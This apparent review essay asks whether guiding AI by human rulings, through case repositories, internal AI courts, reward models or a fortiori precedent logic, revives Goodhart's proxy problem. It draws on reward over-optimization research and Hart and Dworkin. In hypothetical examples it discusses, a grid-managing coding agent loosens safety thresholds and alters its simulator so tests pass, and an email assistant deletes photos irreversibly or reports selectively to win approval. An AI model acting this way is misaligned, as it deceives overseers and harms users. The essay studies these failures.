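# Does Learning from Human Precedents Recreate the Proxy Problem?

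## Guiding an AI by human rulings, and the worry about proxies

Developers have to convey to an AI system what behaviour people want. They usually do this before deploying the system, with a list of principles or a formula that rewards some results over others. Since 2023 a few computer scientists and lawyers have proposed something closer to the common law, in which people decide particular cases and the AI treats those decisions as precedents. A *ruling* is a human decision on one case of AI behaviour. The *precedent base* is the stored collection of rulings that the AI consults or that its developers train it on. No collection covers every case, so the AI also needs an *extension rule*, which is whatever it has learned that takes it from past rulings to a verdict on a case nobody has ruled on.

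Supporters of guiding an AI by human rulings hope to avoid the proxy problem that comes with objectives fixed in advance. Critics suspect that the rule for extending those rulings to new cases recreates the problem.

### Goodhart's law and the proxy problem

The worry is Goodhart's law, an adage from economics. OpenAI's 2022 explainer *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure is a *proxy*, a stand-in that somebody optimizes in place of what people want. Proxies are hard to avoid when the real aim takes a lot of effort to observe. OpenAI wanted its language models to give helpful answers, but judging helpfulness takes a careful human reader. It therefore trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict human preferences, and used the predictions as its target.

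*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a feed of videos or posts to show how a proxy goes wrong. The feed's designers care about four qualities: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's true value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are finite, the model caps the sum of the squares of these four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality.

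Suppose diversity and well-being can fall as low as zero. The best possible feed scores 5 on each of the four qualities, for a true total of 20 and a proxy score of 10. But the system can get a higher proxy score by cutting diversity and well-being to zero and putting everything into the other two qualities, which then reach about 7.1 each. The proxy score and the true total are then both 14.1, so the feed is worse than the one that scored 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a chronological or random ranking, which is rich in diversity and well-being. At first the true value rises along with the proxy, because giving up a little diversity adds a lot of engagement. Then the true value levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two qualities the designers choose to measure.

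The example is a special case of a theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when resources are limited, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something people care about eventually leaves them worse off than when they started, by an arbitrarily large margin. The theorem assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted quality can fall a long way. These are strong assumptions, and in some real tasks the things people value don't all compete for the same resources. But adding more qualities to the proxy may not prevent the harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework to an AI that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and still finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic.

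Fixing the objective in advance matters because its designers have to guess which shortcuts a capable system will find. Once they have written it, nothing the system does can change the text, though the designers can patch it afterwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure once somebody has identified it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude beforehand.

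### Optimization pressure and how to measure it

A bad proxy does little harm if the AI barely optimizes for it. *Optimization pressure* is how hard an AI searches for options that score well. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the AI drafts *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When *n* = 1, there is no optimization pressure.

To compare amounts of pressure, researchers commonly use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the system's behaviour after optimization and its starting behaviour. Write π₀(*y*) for the probability that the original system produces output *y*, and π(*y*) for the probability after optimization. Then

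KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) · log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In words: take each output the system now gives, ask how many times likelier it has become, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. If every output the system now gives has become 2.72 times as likely as before, the divergence is one nat.

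OpenAI offers a helpful way to picture this. Let a system keep drawing answers until one lands in some chosen set, and keep that one. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the chance that a single draw would have landed there. Holding a system to behaviour it used to show once in a thousand tries therefore costs about 6.9 nats. For best-of-*n* sampling there is an exact formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It gives these values:

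| Answers drafted (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Each further nat multiplies the number of drafts by nearly three, which soon makes the method impractical. To optimize harder, developers use reinforcement learning, adjusting the system itself, step by step, toward outputs that score well. OpenAI reported in 2022 that in tasks such as summarization it could typically reach about 10 nats this way before performance on the true objective began to fall.

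That decline is *over-optimization*, when further increases in the proxy score lower the true score. A common precaution is to cap the divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats such a cap, or KL budget, as the constraint on optimization pressure.

Ten nats is not a danger line for every system, though, because KL is a good gauge within one method of optimization but a poor one across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar gain. Some changes to a system's behaviour add KL without changing either score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can transform behaviour while adding almost no KL.

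### Rulings as an alternative

Apart from Goodhart's law, written principles have the weakness that somebody has to interpret them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using principles written in plain language. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares such principles to laws, and adds that applying rules to novel circumstances has often been difficult and caused major controversy. University of Washington researchers ask what "harmless" means for a chatbot in online therapy, and doubt that high-level guidelines alone can answer the question. Some developers have already moved partway toward using cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, pairs each principle with sample prompts and with allowed and disallowed answers, and Lawfare says it reads like case law.

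The Washington group has worked out the idea in the most detail. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a method for building a precedent base and test parts of the method on requests for legal advice. They began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The company has millions of American users, sells their data and runs ads.

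In August 2023 the group held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. For each case, the experts saw five kinds of answer an AI might give: a warning that the question violates content policy, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which kinds were appropriate and which features of the case made them so. For the game company, the features they named included the states it operates in, whether any users are minors, and whether the ad providers also collect data.

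Feng and colleagues use these features, which they call key dimensions, to generate more cases. They give the language model GPT-4 a seed case, one dimension and the number of variations to write. Asked for three variations on the ad providers' conduct, it produced one in which the providers collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they collect data and share it. Members of the public then rate the five answers to each case from 1 to 5 on how appropriate the answer is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also edit cases that are unclear or lack a needed detail.

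The repository is separate from any particular model, so different models can use it. A model facing a new question would retrieve similar cases and work out a response from the judgments attached to them. The group intends its cases to supplement written principles. It bases the cases' authority on the democratic process behind them, because people who dislike a ruling may still accept it if they had a fair part in making it.

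In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) start instead with disputes that arise after a model is in use. They complain that the rules for today's models are "essentially frozen between releases". They propose a court inside each AI company, which would work roughly as follows.

1. A user who objects to a response presses a button and describes the problem in a few sentences. The model may also flag a case itself when it is unsure how its rules apply.
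2. An AI system sorts the flags. It asks whether the rules are already clear, whether principles conflict and whether the answer would matter to many users. It might also require that a minimum number of people have raised the same issue.
3. Human judges, perhaps five to seven employees who do nothing else, choose which of the remaining cases to hear. They investigate the questions themselves instead of refereeing between opposing lawyers, and they may invite written arguments from the public.
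4. The court publishes its decision and its reasons in plain language. The company uses the opinions as examples to train the next model, and also keeps them as a live dataset that a model can consult when it meets a hard case.

Darmon and Reed expect such a court to avoid the failure of Meta's Oversight Board, which decided too few cases, and decided them too narrowly, to steer content moderation. Their design is untested. A model could learn things from the court's opinions that it could not learn from the case repository's ratings. A rating records only that people found an answer inappropriate, while an opinion also explains why, and how to weigh one principle against another.

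Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and models share a basic structure. A judge extends patterns from earlier cases to the present one, much as a model extends patterns from its training data to a new prompt. When several extensions fit the past equally well, the judge chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy and gives reasons, which guide whoever decides the next case. Caputo finds cases attractive for guiding AI because they give a term like fairness some content that people have chosen, whereas a bare instruction to be fair leaves the model to fill in the meaning from its training data.

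But Caputo also raises a point made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so someone or something must decide which similarities matter. In the Washington proposal, experts name the dimensions for comparing cases, but Caputo writes that even then nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from its repository. How a model derives a rule from rulings is therefore a separate question, and the dispute over proxies depends on what that rule is like.

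### The two positions

Critics argue that using human rulings changes where the objective comes from but doesn't solve the proxy problem. At any given moment, the rule that extends those rulings to new cases is a definite function from cases to verdicts. An AI that searches hard for options the rule approves will drift toward edge cases far from every ruling, where the rulings constrain the rule least. Marklund and colleagues count a reward function fitted to human choices as a proxy like any other.

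Defenders reply that this describes the system at only one point in time. They argue that every new ruling revises the extension rule, and that the AI's odd choices reveal the cases where people most need to rule. Feng and colleagues want questions without close precedents to be added to the repository as new cases. Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest continual updating as a possible remedy, but leave open under what conditions it would prevent catastrophe.

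### Facts that would favour each side

Whether the proxy problem returns depends largely on how the AI uses its extension rule. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues concern objectives that score outcomes, for which an agent may search a vast space of strategies. They do not cover objectives that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. If developers turn rulings into a reward model and train the AI hard to score well on it, the critics' worry applies. An AI that drafts one ordinary plan and checks it against the precedents optimizes against the rule much less, which supports the defenders. Darmon and Reed's court could fall into either case, since its opinions would both train the next model and serve as a reference for the current one. Checking also becomes a way of optimizing against the rule if the AI redrafts its plan until one version passes.

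The speed of rulings also matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a case where people replace the proxy at regular intervals. If people always target the qualities they care most about at that moment, and the AI wastes no resources, then a higher proxy score means a better world as long as the world stays close enough to its present state. People can repeat this process if each update arrives before the AI moves the world outside that range. This result favours the defenders, but only if rulings arrive quickly enough relative to how fast the AI changes things.

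The value of a ruling also depends on whether people can undo the mistake it corrects. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. If somebody notices in time, a ruling against loosening thresholds repairs the damage, and defenders of learning from precedents can count the episode as a success. After a blackout, the same ruling can only help prevent later ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the extreme case, in which an AI may destroy any amount of value in any length of time, however short, and find that the safest policy is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing from it.

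## How an AI gets from past rulings to a rule for new cases

An AI can extend past rulings to a new case in at least three ways. It can look up similar cases and reason from them. It can use a reward model that its developers trained on the rulings. Or it can extend a ruling only to cases where the precedent allows only one answer. These methods differ in how much they add to what people decided.

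### Looking up similar cases

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a three-step method that either people or a language model can follow. Chen and Zhang work at the University of Washington, where the case repository also comes from.

1. *Retrieval.* An embedding model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system uses these lists to find the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
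2. *Selection.* A person or a language model looks at each of the 15, along with its verdict, and marks it as a precedent for the new case or as one that doesn't apply. Nobody has to give a reason.
3. *Decision.* The system adopts the most common verdict among the selected precedents. If two verdicts tie, it follows the precedent closest to the new case.

Suppose someone comments in a video game forum with a link to a chat server. The system finds 15 earlier comments, and a moderator marks five of them as precedents. Moderators had removed four of those five, so the system removes the new comment too.

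Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. One was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities about games, the coronavirus and personal conflicts. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as a particular group would rate them. They recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers, and also gave the tasks to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, people and the model also did the tasks with written guidelines, such as a community's posted rules. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the real moderators' decision or the group's average rating.

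| Whose judgments the verdicts should match | Gain over guidelines, people (points) | Gain over guidelines, language model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Personal conflicts forum | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains are in percentage points of accuracy, and all are statistically significant except those for the personal conflicts forum. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because its moderators are lenient even in ambiguous cases.

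The participants also gave a verdict of their own after reading the precedents, which they were free to ignore. In the four groups where precedents helped, these free verdicts had no significant advantage over verdicts from written guidelines. Reading old cases wasn't enough, then. Accuracy rose only when a mechanical vote among the selected cases fixed the verdict. (The personal conflicts forum was again the exception: free verdicts there beat the guidelines by 20 points.)

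The experiment was small, and the human result for the coronavirus forum comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang also drew the precedents and the test cases at random from the same pool, so many test cases probably closely resembled precedents. The gains are therefore evidence about ordinary cases but provide little evidence about edge cases.

If nobody selects any of the 15 retrieved precedents, the system treats them all as tied with no votes, and the tie-breaking rule picks the one closest to the new question. So even a question unlike anything in the precedent base gets the verdict from the nearest old case.

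### Training a reward model on judgments

A reward model usually learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Rulings fit this format easily, since a ruling that one answer is acceptable and another isn't amounts to a comparison between them. Developers commonly link the choices to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

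P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

Suppose there are three possible replies to the game company that wanted a legal strategy: a follow-up question, a general answer and a refusal. If 100 people compare the follow-up question with the general answer and 80 prefer the question, the odds are 4 to 1, so the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39 points. If another 100 people compare the general answer with the refusal and 60 prefer the general answer, the odds are 1.5 to 1, for a lead of about 0.41. The formula then predicts how the follow-up question would do against the refusal, even though nobody has compared them. The leads add up to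 1.79, which means odds of 6 to 1, so 86% of people should prefer the question. This prediction assumes that a single scale captures everyone's preferences, and a real poll might come out differently.

So far the scores belong to three particular replies. A reward model goes further by computing the score from the text itself, usually with a neural network. During training, the developers adjust the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimizing

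−Σ log P(people prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. Afterwards the network can score any text, including a reply to a question nobody has ever ruled on. Nothing in the score marks such a reply as unfamiliar. Since only differences matter, a score of 2.3 doesn't tell anyone whether people have judged a thousand similar answers or none.

A court or panel typically rules on a case only once, which creates a further difficulty. If people prefer A in the only comparison, the formula fits better the larger A's lead over B gets, without limit. Training will keep widening that lead until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large weights or the developers ending the run. The model's confidence in the ruling therefore depends partly on those training choices.

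Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty pointed out in 2022 that it is also hard to know what a trained network has learned about right and wrong. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) still use learning but try to make the result readable. They start from the philosophical view that the right action depends on the balance of weighted reasons. Their system tries many sets of weights, keeps and varies those that best reproduce the known verdicts, and applies the final weights to new cases.

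In a simple example from Alcaraz and colleagues, you promised your mother that you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece, who stole another child's toy earlier that day, would like it too. Your promise and your pleasure in the cake each have a weight of 2. Your niece's hunger has a weight of 3 and her pleasure 2, while the theft has a weight of 3 against giving her any cake. If the weights simply add up, eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2, so you should eat it. Without the theft, giving it away would score 5 and your niece would get the cake. In this example, the extension rule is a short list of numbers that anyone can inspect. The full method also lets circumstances raise, lower or cancel a weight.

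### Extending a ruling only when the precedent forces the answer

Lawyers have a more cautious way to use a precedent, called *a fortiori* reasoning ("with even greater reason"). If a claim succeeded on weak evidence, a similar claim with stronger evidence should succeed too. Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, made this reasoning precise in his *result model* of precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) applies the model to the question of whether a machine-learning classifier's verdict is consistent with past decisions.

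The result model describes each case by its factors, each of which favours one side. Suppose people allowed an action in a case with a set of factors *P* in its favour and a set *Q* against it. In a new case, the factors in favour are *P*′ and those against are *Q*′. The precedent forces the same verdict if

*P* ⊆ *P*′ and *Q*′ ⊆ *Q*.

A past ruling that allowed an action applies to a new case if the new case has everything that supported the action before and nothing new against it. When people forbade the action, the same test works with the sides reversed. If no precedent passes the test, the case stays open.

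Consider an AI assistant that manages someone's email and calendar, and suppose people must rule on when it may act without checking with its user. Three factors matter. It counts in favour of acting that the action is reversible, and that the user asked for it. It counts against acting that the action affects someone else. There are two rulings so far:

- The assistant moved a meeting with a colleague, unasked. It could easily have moved the meeting back. People allow this.
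- The user asked the assistant to send a colleague an angry email, and it did. Nobody can unsend the email. People rule that the assistant should have checked first.

Three yes-or-no factors make eight possible cases, which come out as follows.

| Reversible? | User asked? | Affects someone else? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | May act (the meeting ruling) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | May act |
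| Yes | No | No | May act |
| Yes | Yes | No | May act |
| No | Yes | Yes | Must check (the email ruling) |
| No | No | Yes | Must check |
| No | Yes | No | Open |
| No | No | No | Open |

Two rulings settle six of the eight cases. The two unsettled cases involve irreversible actions that affect only the user, such as permanently deleting the user's old photos. Most people would surely want the assistant to check before deleting photos that nobody asked it to delete, but the email ruling doesn't imply that it must. The argument for checking is weaker in one respect, because the email affected a colleague and the deletion affects only the user.

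A ruling settles more cases when the winning side had less in its favor. Let *n* be the number of factors, and let *k* be the number of factors present that supported the winner plus the number of opposing factors that were absent. The ruling settles 2^(*n* − *k*) of the 2^*n* possible cases. For the meeting, *k* is 1 and the ruling settles four cases; for the email, *k* is 2 and it settles two. With 20 factors and a *k* of 10, a ruling settles 1,024 of 1,048,576 cases, or about one in a thousand.

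Rulings can also contradict each other. Imagine that a second panel considers a case where the user asked the assistant to move a meeting with a colleague, and rules that the assistant should have checked first. The panel ruled against acting even though this case had more in favour of acting than the original meeting did. The next time the assistant considers moving a meeting unasked, one precedent requires it to act and the other requires it to check. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a legal example with the same structure, in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff in a new case and another requires a decision for the defendant. Someone then has to withdraw a ruling or decide which one prevails.

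In 2022, Canavotto and Horty proposed building machine ethics out of precedents. The constraints would accumulate as people decided cases, so nobody would have to write a complete set of principles beforehand. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a research seminar report, includes Canavotto's summary of the project, which was by then joint work with Eric Pacuit. Canavotto describes a body of norms that grows in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances", and discusses a robot childminder as a possible use. In a household, for example, each parent could contribute decisions as situations came up.

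The proposal uses the reason model, a close relative of the result model that also takes into account why people decided as they did. Horty argued in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that courts are best thought of as building a shared ranking of reasons case by case, not as making and revising rules. The choice of model matters when a ruling comes with an explanation. Suppose people let the assistant move a meeting at the user's request. The result model extends this ruling only to reversible actions that the user requested, which covers two of the eight cases. If people explain that reversibility alone was enough, the reason model extends it to every reversible action, which covers four. A court that publishes its reasons could therefore settle more cases with the same number of rulings.

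Both models rely on somebody to list the factors and say which side each one favours. Alcaraz and colleagues note that some philosophers reject the idea that a reason always favours the same side. For example, a user's request normally favours acting, but if the assistant suspects that a thief has taken over the account, the request may be a reason to check. If a factor is missing or assigned to the wrong side, the a fortiori test would give bad verdicts, although people can at least read the list and dispute it.

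### Why rulings alone don't pick out a rule

Any finite set of rulings fits many rules that disagree about other cases. In the cake example, if we raise the weight of the promise from 2 to 4 and cut the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, eating the cake still beats giving it away, by 6 to 4, so the new weights fit the original verdict just as well. But if the niece had stolen nothing, eating would win by 6 to 5 under the new weights, whereas she would get the cake under the old ones.

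When every factor is yes-or-no, we can count the rules that agree with the rulings. The meeting and email rulings fix two of the assistant's eight cases. The other six could each go either way, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules. For any case without a ruling, 32 of these rules allow the action and 32 require a check, so the rulings alone don't favour either answer. The a fortiori requirement leaves three of the 64 rules, which differ only on the two open cases. One requires a check in both, one allows the action in both, and one allows it only if the user asked for it. With 20 factors, even 1,000 rulings on different cases would leave more than a million cases without a direct ruling.

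Something besides the rulings must therefore determine which rule the AI learns. For a reward model, it is partly how developers train it. Suppose every comparison pairs a longer answer that urges the user to see a lawyer with a shorter one that doesn't, and people prefer the longer answer four times out of five. A very simple reward model might add *a* points for urging a lawyer and *b* points for the extra length. Fitting the comparisons makes *a* + *b* about 1.39 but doesn't determine how to divide the total. That division decides which answer scores higher when the model compares a short answer that urges a lawyer with a long one that doesn't.

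- If urging a lawyer gets all the credit, the model predicts that 80% of people will prefer the short answer.
- If length gets all the credit, it predicts 20%.
- If the developers penalize the sum of the squares of the weights, as they often do to keep weights small, the model divides the credit equally and predicts 50%.

People's judgments support all three predictions equally well. A large neural network has many more such leanings, which come from its design and from the text it was trained on before the rulings.

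In Case Law Grounding, much of the choice depends on the similarity measure and on what the language model treats as relevant. The number of retrieved cases also has an effect, even when the precedent base stays the same. Chen and Zhang simulated retrieving fewer than 15 cases and found that accuracy became unpredictable with only one or three. In the games forum, accuracy was still improving at ten.

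There is direct evidence that different language models fill such gaps differently, although it concerns written rules rather than past rulings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* adapts 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude. The researchers asked five open-weight models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including one about desiring only "humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

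Even a little inconsistency makes it likely that at least one of five models will dissent. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict just 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of all conversations. The 85% figure is harder to dismiss, since each model would have to depart from the usual verdict about 32% of the time. The disagreement also follows a pattern. The researchers had each model read the rules narrowly, by their text, and then broadly, by their purpose, and checked which reading matched the verdicts it gave without such instructions. All five favored broad readings overall, some much more than others, but on a few rules, such as one against toxicity and racism, most models favored the narrow reading. For the most disputed rules, the models' verdicts generally moved closer together when all five were told to use the same method of interpretation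 instead of each using its own.

A language model has to make the same sort of judgment when it decides whether an old case is relevant to a new one. It also has to do so when it applies Horty's test, because it must first decide which factors are present. Two models that agree on every precedent could still disagree about whether cancelling a shared gym membership would "affect someone else".

### Which methods leave cases open

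Case Law Grounding and reward models return an answer for every case. In the automated version of Case Law Grounding, once developers have fixed the precedents, the embedding model, the language model and the tie-breaking rule, every possible comment has a verdict, or a fixed probability of each verdict if the language model's output is partly random. This mapping from comments to verdicts is an extension rule, even though nobody wrote it down or could easily do so. A reward model's scores also form an extension rule of this kind. In the human version of Case Law Grounding, by contrast, people judge the relevance of precedents afresh in each new case, so part of the extension is a new human decision.

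Developers could make either method withhold a verdict in some cases, for example when the nearest precedent is too different from the new case. They would still have to choose how to measure that difference and where to set the cut-off, and past rulings don't settle those choices or the new cases.

Horty's result model leaves some cases undecided without using any cut-off. Once someone has fixed the factors and identified them in a case, the model extends past rulings only as far as a fortiori reasoning allows. The AI may therefore often have no verdict, and must then ask people or fall back on some default. If its developers fill these gaps with a similarity search or a reward model, they bring back a full extension rule and apply it to exactly the cases that worry the critics, those the precedents leave open.

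## What a rule learned from rulings could get wrong

Critics who call the extension rule a proxy need to say what it is a proxy for. In one of the two cases that the rulings on the email assistant left open, the user's storage is full, and the assistant permanently deletes some old photos without asking because its extension rule allows it. Whether the rule has made a mistake depends on what its verdicts should match. There are at least three candidates: the ruling the judges would actually give, the ruling they would give with full information and time to reflect, and values that hold whatever the judges say.

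### Three possible targets

If the target is the ruling the judges would actually give, the extension rule is a forecast, and a new ruling directly shows whether it was wrong. The proxy charge makes sense here, since forecasts can go badly wrong in unfamiliar cases, but this target also allows some bad behaviour. If the assistant reports the deletion without mentioning that the user had no other copies, and the judges approve, then the forecast of approval was correct. An AI could match this target perfectly by learning what persuades the judges.

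If the target is the ruling the judges would give with full information and time to reflect, then both their approval and the forecast were mistaken. A new ruling can reveal this if someone has since told the judges about the missing copies, but judges who still don't know about them will repeat the mistake. The proxy charge then applies at two points, because the extension rule is a proxy for the rulings and the rulings are a proxy for what better-informed judges would decide.

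Values that hold regardless of what judges say are the most demanding target. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a woman against her will, in an opinion that Caputo calls infamous. If that decision was unjust, it would have remained unjust even if every judge had endorsed it after long reflection, and an AI trained on such rulings would learn the injustice along with the law. A new ruling may prompt people to reconsider, but it can't settle whether the decision was unjust, because it comes from the same fallible source. Although the proxy charge is easy to state for this target, it is very hard to test.

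Whether and when a rule went wrong can depend on which of these targets it is measured against. Caputo notes that Sunstein once counted *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion, among the fixed points that later legal reasoning has to fit. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. An extension rule that had learned to follow *Roe* would have been accurate as a forecast for decades, then become wrong without changing. Measured against independent values, it would have been either right the whole time or wrong the whole time. If the target is informed rulings, the answer depends on which justices are ruling, because those of 1973 and those of 2022 might still have disagreed after unlimited reflection.

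In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes what an official decides from what is correct. He imagines a cricket scorer whose decisions are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but it is still a mistake because the scorer is supposed to apply the game's scoring rule. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, people would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Its players could predict the scorer's decisions but could never call one wrong. Developers who train an AI only to predict rulings treat those rulings the same way, as decisions that cannot be wrong.

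### Hart's case that some questions have no answer yet

Hart also gives a reason to doubt that every case has a correct answer for judges to find. Suppose a town council bans vehicles from a park. The ban clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words like "vehicle" have a core of settled meaning, but it's unsettled whether they apply to cases at the edge. Hart calls this *open texture*, and examples have it too. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether he should put the hat under his seat.

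Hart holds that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims, and not only their wording, are partly unsettled. When the council banned vehicles, it chose a quiet park over access for cars, but it did not weigh quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars because nobody had thought about them. Research into the council's intentions would not settle the question, since it had no intention about toy cars. Somebody has to weigh the interests and choose, and that choice makes the council's aim more definite.

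Hart grants that people could settle everything in advance in a world with a limited number of known features. The email assistant example is such a world, with only eight possible cases, and a panel could rule on all of them. A real deletion has many more features, such as whether the photos show a relative who has died or whether the user has been complaining about storage.

If Hart is right, there is no correct answer yet on whether the deletion is acceptable, and the extension rule errs by approving it as if the question were already answered. Hart describes a similar vice in lawyers, formalism, which settles future issues "in advance, but also in the dark". A reward model that scores every possible action does much the same in every open case.

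This argument applies only to unsettled cases. Hart points out that English courts have no single method for extracting a rule from a precedent, yet in the vast majority of decided cases there is very little doubt about what the rule is. Even in unsettled cases, judges are not free to do whatever they like. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, analyses a 1956 paper in which Hart places discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule, as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding. A judge who decided the toy car case by tossing a coin would be doing the job badly, even if either answer was open. An extension rule could likewise go wrong in how it decides a case that has no uniquely correct answer.

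### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that even hard cases generally have right answers and that judges have a duty to look for them. He accused Hart of giving judges "strong discretion", meaning that no legal standard binds them in hard cases. Shiner, a legal philosopher, argues that the charge fails, but that Hart left himself open to it with his metaphors.

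Caputo describes Dworkin's method as two tests. A judge first works out several principles that could decide the case and discards those that don't *fit* most of the important precedents. The judge then asks which remaining principle shows the community's legal record in its *best light* morally. In an example Dworkin gives, people who take off their hats out of courtesy have to ask what courtesy requires, and in a new setting it may require something quite unlike the old custom. The son in Hart's church could therefore ask what taking off a hat is for, instead of only copying his father.

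Dworkin's tests suggest an answer about the photos. Three rules for irreversible actions that affect only the user survived the a fortiori requirement, and all three fit the two rulings: the assistant always checks first, never checks, or checks unless the user asked for the action. A judge might then decide that people should control what happens to their own belongings, and that the last rule respects this best. On that view, the unrequested deletion would be wrong even before anyone had ruled on it.

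But another careful judge might give more weight to sparing users constant interruptions. Dworkin leaves judges to balance their own sense of justice against the community's views, and Caputo doubts that a court of Dworkin's ideal judges would decide consistently. Dworkin can reply that a right answer may exist even when judges disagree. Still, a new ruling would be only one judge's attempt to find it. The right answer might also change as rulings accumulate, since later principles have to fit the new rulings too.

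Sunstein takes a position between these two. In a passage Caputo quotes, Sunstein suggests that there may be no test of truth in law beyond our considered judgments about particular cases, once we have made them consistent with each other. Sunstein also observes that people often agree on a result without agreeing on the reason for it. An AI that learns from rulings can therefore receive a clear ruling with no shared rule behind it. One judge may approve of moving the meeting because the assistant could move it back, and another because meetings are trivial. Their disagreement will show only in a case where the two reasons lead to different rulings.

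In an earlier paper, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), Caputo draws on Hart and Sunstein to suggest how developers could make AI principles more precise. When someone supports a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate examples of its application, and the person would mark the ones that match what they meant. Caputo presents this as a way to learn how people think about a principle. If Hart is right, it would do so only for easy examples. On hard ones, people would be making up their minds as they answered, so the exercise would partly create the views it was meant to measure.

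### Goodhart's law without a single true objective

People can reject a result when they see it, even if they had no exact target beforehand. Defenders of learning from rulings therefore can't rule out Goodhart's law by appealing to Hart's argument, as they might try to do. Even if an open case has no correct answer before the ruling, the extension rule can still diverge from what people would accept.

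In Hart's example of price regulation, nobody can say in advance exactly what a fair rate is for a vital service, but an extortionate rate would defeat any aim the regulators could have. Hart adds that such extremes are unlikely in practice and that the difficult cases lie in between. That is reasonable for ordinary businesses under ordinary pressure, but a system that searches hard for high scores may go straight to the extremes, where people's aims are often clear enough for them to reject what it finds.

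Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), shows mathematically how little of a target the problem needs. Neth starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources, in which maximizing a fixed proxy eventually drives every quality it omits to its lowest possible level. Their theorem about harm treats true value as a quantity that can fall without limit. Neth replaces this with a weaker condition:

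- some omitted quality is above its minimum today, and
- every achievable state in which that quality is at its minimum is worse than today.

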